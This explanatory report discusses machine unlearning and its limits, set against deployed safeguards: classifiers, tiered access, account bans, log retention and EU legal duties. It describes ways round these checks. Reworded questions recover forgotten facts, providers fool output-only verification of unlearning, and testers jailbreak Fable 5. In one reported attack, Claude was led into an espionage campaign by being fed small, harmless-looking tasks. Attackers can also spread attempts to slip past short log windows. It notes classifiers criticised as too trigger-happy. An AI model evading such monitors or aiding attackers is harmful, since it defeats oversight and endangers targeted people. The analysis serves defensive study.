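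An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing requests more likely to cause a leak. In the audit by Rybak and colleagues, revised questions recovered far more than plain ones, so a guarantee calibrated on the plain questions would not have covered them. The provider could add revised questions to its calibration set, but an attacker who sees the replies can switch to wordings outside that set.

Alkhatib and colleagues accept this limitation but consider it manageable, and point to versions of the method that allow for changes in the data. These can help when the provider knows how future requests will differ from the calibration set or can limit the difference, for example when a service starts to attract more Spanish speakers. An attacker looking for whatever the calibration set missed gives the provider no such information.

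### The case for removal

If a fact is no longer in the weights, and the model cannot infer it from the facts that remain, no question will recover it. Unlike an output check, this protection stays with the weights when someone copies them. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that output guarantees do not stop people from reconstructing training data from the weights, and call work on that problem necessary and complementary.

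Alkhatib and colleagues also argue that claims about outputs are hard to forge, because anyone with suitable test questions can check them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show how a provider could pass such checks while leaving the knowledge in place. They tested image classifiers, either changing only the final layer or intercepting the exact images named in the deletion request and returning substitute predictions. On average, 97% to 98% of these attempts fooled verification methods that look only at outputs. This might count as successful unlearning under Alkhatib and colleagues' definition, which allows any mechanism that controls the outputs. But a filter that recognises only exact images would miss an altered copy, so the auditor needs test cases that the provider has not seen.

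Zhou and colleagues' test compares the original and unlearned models' activations on the forgotten examples. It measures changes in which units respond, in the direction of the activations, and in which other examples the model represents as similar. It makes the same comparison on examples the model should keep, so that a general change in the model is not mistaken for forgetting. The test was right 95% to 99% of the time and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. It needs access to the activations but not the weights.

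A change in a model's activations does not prove that knowledge is gone. RMU changes activations, yet a little fine-tuning can restore the answers. An auditor would still need to retrain the model on part of the forget set, and even that cannot prove that no knowledge remains.

Removal also doesn't stop people from combining permitted answers, and a provider can limit how much one person collects only if it knows which requests are theirs. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues showed that request histories stop being useful when a service cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person. Identity checks therefore have to link a person's accounts reliably or make new ones costly to obtain.

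## Reports from deployed services and legal duties to keep logs

Companies that run the most widely used models check requests and answers, verify some customers' identities and keep logs. None appears to have said publicly that it also relies on unlearning, whether for hazardous knowledge, personal data or copyrighted work. The evidence about these safeguards in deployed services therefore comes from models that still hold the knowledge.

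### What operators do instead of unlearning

Developers limit access to dangerous knowledge with classifiers and by training models to refuse, according to Anthropic's post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The post also describes an experimental alternative, GRAM, which gives a model a removable group of extra neurons for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, only the virology group learns from it. The developer can then delete that group from the public version and keep it for approved users. With four subjects, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 possible versions.

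In tests of GRAM on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. A little fine-tuning reversed an unlearning method applied after training. But the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model.

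OpenAI has filtered hazardous biology out of training data. For a model with public weights, it reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in Fortune (2025). Filtering keeps a model from learning the material, so the model doesn't need to unlearn it.

In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers to stop information about a person from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, but does not promise to remove it from the model's weights. OpenAI decides each case by weighing privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. The Decoder reported that, in an earlier dispute, OpenAI said it could not correct one public figure's data without filtering out everything about that person. ChatGPT can also search the web, so even a model that had forgotten someone could find the information and repeat it. Preventing this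 would require a check on the search results or the answer.

Promises about copyrighted work concern future training. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) quotes the music-policy writer Chris Castle, who warns musicians that a promise to leave their songs out of future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them.

### Different access for different customers

Anthropic's recent releases resemble the structured access that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, but without the unlearning. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. According to *Project Glasswing*, an unofficial summary of the model's safety documentation, classifiers monitor the partners' use of the model but do not block it. Anthropic therefore has to rely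 on this monitoring to notice when a partner misuses the model or someone steals a partner's account.

In June, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), approved partners get Claude Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted, and everyone else gets Claude Fable 5. Fable's added classifiers flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building rival frontier models. In the chat apps, a flagged request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the app shows the user which model answered. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal by default, along with its category. These notices help innocent customers understand what happened, but they also show attackers which wordings trigger the classifiers.

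In a test of hacking ability that allowed up to 300 turns, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. A flag at that point may stop an attack that needs many steps, but it would not protect a fact such as Montenegro's genre, which the model could reveal in its first reply.

The published false-alarm figures measure different things. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of sensitive but harmless requests through the developer interface and 0.49% in the chat app. These rates may not include switches to the weaker model, which happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and planned to improve precision later.

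OpenAI also varies its safeguards by customer. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A provider of an unlearned model could similarly apply a stricter cut-off to an account after it sends a few suspicious questions about Montenegro. This would do less harm than a ban if the suspicion were wrong.

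### A government test of the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to give single answers about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, they extended it to tasks in which the model uses software tools, and the model sometimes completed several harmful steps. They could not reliably get it to complete a long hacking task. Anthropic published these as interim results, with testing still under way at release. The institute cautioned that the time its testers needed does not measure the safeguards' relative strength, partly because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

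For unlearning, the success within the first few hours is the more relevant result, because a single answer can reveal a forgotten fact.

Another outside tester, whom Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. The institute's testers got the model to comply with single requests by using a jailbreak they had developed themselves. A provider that tests its safeguards only against published attacks may therefore miss new jailbreaks that a skilled attacker could develop in an afternoon.

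Anthropic's public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts. None produced a universal jailbreak, though two succeeded on one task each. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind conversations and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards.

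### Bans and appeals

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and receiving 35,000 appeals. For the second half, it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Those reversals amount to about 3.3% of the appeals and 0.12% of the bans.

Neither percentage is a false-positive rate. They also don't establish what share of bans were mistaken, because many people who lose an account unfairly may never appeal. If only one in ten people banned by mistake appealed successfully, the 1,700 reversals would mean 17,000 mistaken bans, or 1.2% of the total. The bans also cover every kind of violation, so they are weak evidence of how well Anthropic detects attempts to extract dangerous knowledge. The number of bans could double because misuse increased, detection improved or more people signed up.

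### How long problems went unnoticed

Some of the most specific figures on response times come from failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

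In the other failure, which lasted eleven months, a setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking of biological weapons content on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. The same setting stopped the system from recording flags for reviewers to see, so two layers of defence failed together. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges on these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026.

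Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could afterwards use Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message a person had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that nothing serious happened, although its strength depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Without the transcripts, Anthropic would have had almost no evidence either way.

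### What threat reports leave out

Operators also publish accounts of attackers they have caught. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split their work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing. Claude did not recognise the attack from the individual tasks, but Anthropic detected it by looking across many requests. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few, some of them before Anthropic detected the campaign.

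A later threat report by Anthropic (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Such reports help readers learn how attackers behave, but they cannot show how many attackers the operator missed. The Associated Press (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified. That would be true whether Anthropic had identified nearly all of the malicious activity or hardly any. An operator that catches 45 attackers has a recall of 90% if there were 50 on its service, but only 10% if there were 450.

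An operator could estimate the total if it had two independent ways of finding attackers. If its log review finds *a* of them, outside tips identify *b*, and *m* appear in both groups, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

If the operator finds 40 attackers through logs and 20 through tips, with 10 in both groups, the estimated total is 80. The operator would have found 50 of them, leaving about 30 undetected. The formula assumes that attackers who are easy to find in the logs are no more likely than others to be reported in a tip. In practice, careless attackers are probably easier to find both ways, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The operator can also plant test attacks and count how many its reviewers find, but this measures recall only for the kinds of attack it planted.

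### Keeping logs without reading them

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. One stated reason is that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of the same request, a pattern visible only when the requests are viewed together. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

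Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that this policy overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept none of some business customers' data. Hospitals, banks and law firms may have their own duties to keep data confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI responded with designs that let software look for patterns over time without giving their staff access to the text.

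OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with a key the customer controls. Automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a problem, OpenAI learns only its type and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. The customer can see the full alert and choose whether to share the content, for example to appeal.

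Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system in September 2026. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of them. The customer's own staff receive and review the alerts. This works well against a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen password, but poorly if the customer itself is trying to recover the knowledge, since the alerts would go to the people responsible. Storing logs separately could also make it harder to connect the parts of an attack spread across several customers, unless the software can compare their logs.

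Until that system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable models with no data retention, according to its *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still check these customers' traffic, but Anthropic keeps no history of it to search.

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its zero-retention option does not cover fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them. A provider with similar rules could usually connect a fine-tuning job to questions the customer asks the following week, but perhaps not to questions it asks two months later.

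### What EU law requires

The record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, so they do not cover every chatbot. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period.

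These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

A company that offers an unlearned model as a general chatbot would therefore not have to keep logs under these articles, but it would if it sold the model as a tool for ranking job applicants. The Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as tracking and reporting serious incidents, but it does not require them to store every conversation.

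Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires a record of events but does not generally require providers to store the full text of each exchange. A provider might be able to keep the time, model version and any filter alerts for six months but delete the conversations sooner. It would then have evidence that a filter had fired, but could not search the deleted conversations for leaks the filter had missed.

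### Logs that contain the forgotten data

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Suppose Carmen Montenegro were a real person, and the company had made its model forget her at her request. If a customer later recovered a fact about her, the company's log would contain it. Even a failed attempt might put her personal data in the log, because the customer may have typed some of it into the question.

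The right to erasure does not apply where the law requires the company to keep the data, or where the company needs it for a legal claim. But the AI Act does not require an ordinary chatbot provider to keep these logs. The company would probably have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in securing its service and that the log holds no more data than that requires. Forty failed questions about Montenegro might justify keeping some record for a month, but would hardly justify keeping her details for years.

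A lawsuit can also prevent a provider from deleting its logs after 30 days, even if it had promised to do so. The New York Times and other plaintiffs asked a court to make OpenAI keep all user content indefinitely, and OpenAI objected. OpenAI told users that the request affected the free and several paid versions of ChatGPT, as well as developers without a zero-retention agreement.

Four measures can reduce the conflict, and each makes some recovery attempts harder to detect or investigate.

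| Measure | What it protects | What the provider can no longer do well |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Data disappears after a fixed time | Notice slow attempts, or search old traffic for newly discovered leaks |
| Redaction | The log no longer shows the person's name or details | Check exactly what leaked, or apply a better filter later |
| Hashing | The log holds codes instead of readable text | Recognise rewordings of the same question |
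| Restricted access | Few people can read the data, which still exists | Investigate quickly, or notice what automatic checks missed |

If the provider keeps logs only briefly, an attacker can avoid notice by spreading out the attempts. In the audit example, a 1% chance of a leak per try gave an attacker a 95% chance of success in 300 tries. At one request a day, 300 tries take ten months, but a 30-day log never contains more than 30 of them. The provider could keep a running count for each account after deleting the text. That would preserve some evidence of persistence, but reviewers could not tell whether the count came from an attacker or from a student with an unusual interest.

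Redaction works better if the software replaces a person's name with a consistent label, such as "item 17", instead of blacking it out. Reviewers can then see that an account has asked about the same person forty times. But the software has to recognise the person first, and if the customer describes the person without giving a name, it may leave the description in the log.

Hashing turns text into a fixed-length code. The same text always produces the same code, so the provider can count exact repeats without storing the words. An ordinary hash function gives an unrelated code if even one letter changes, so the 4,220 versions of a question in Rybak and colleagues' search would produce 4,220 different codes. Embeddings would keep similar questions close together, but this also means they reveal more about the text.

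A hash also offers limited privacy when there are few possible inputs. Anyone who suspects that a code stands for one of 200 novelists can hash all 200 names and compare the results. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but not the provider, which holds the key. The codes would therefore usually still be personal data under the GDPR.

Restricting access preserves the most evidence, since the full text remains available for automatic checks and for investigations after a flag. However, people see only what the automatic checks select, so an attempt that those checks miss may stay in the log unread until the provider deletes it. Restricting access is also not erasure, because the provider still has the data. For Montenegro, the provider would do better to combine restricted access with short retention and to replace any leaked fact with a label as soon as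 a reviewer confirms the leak.
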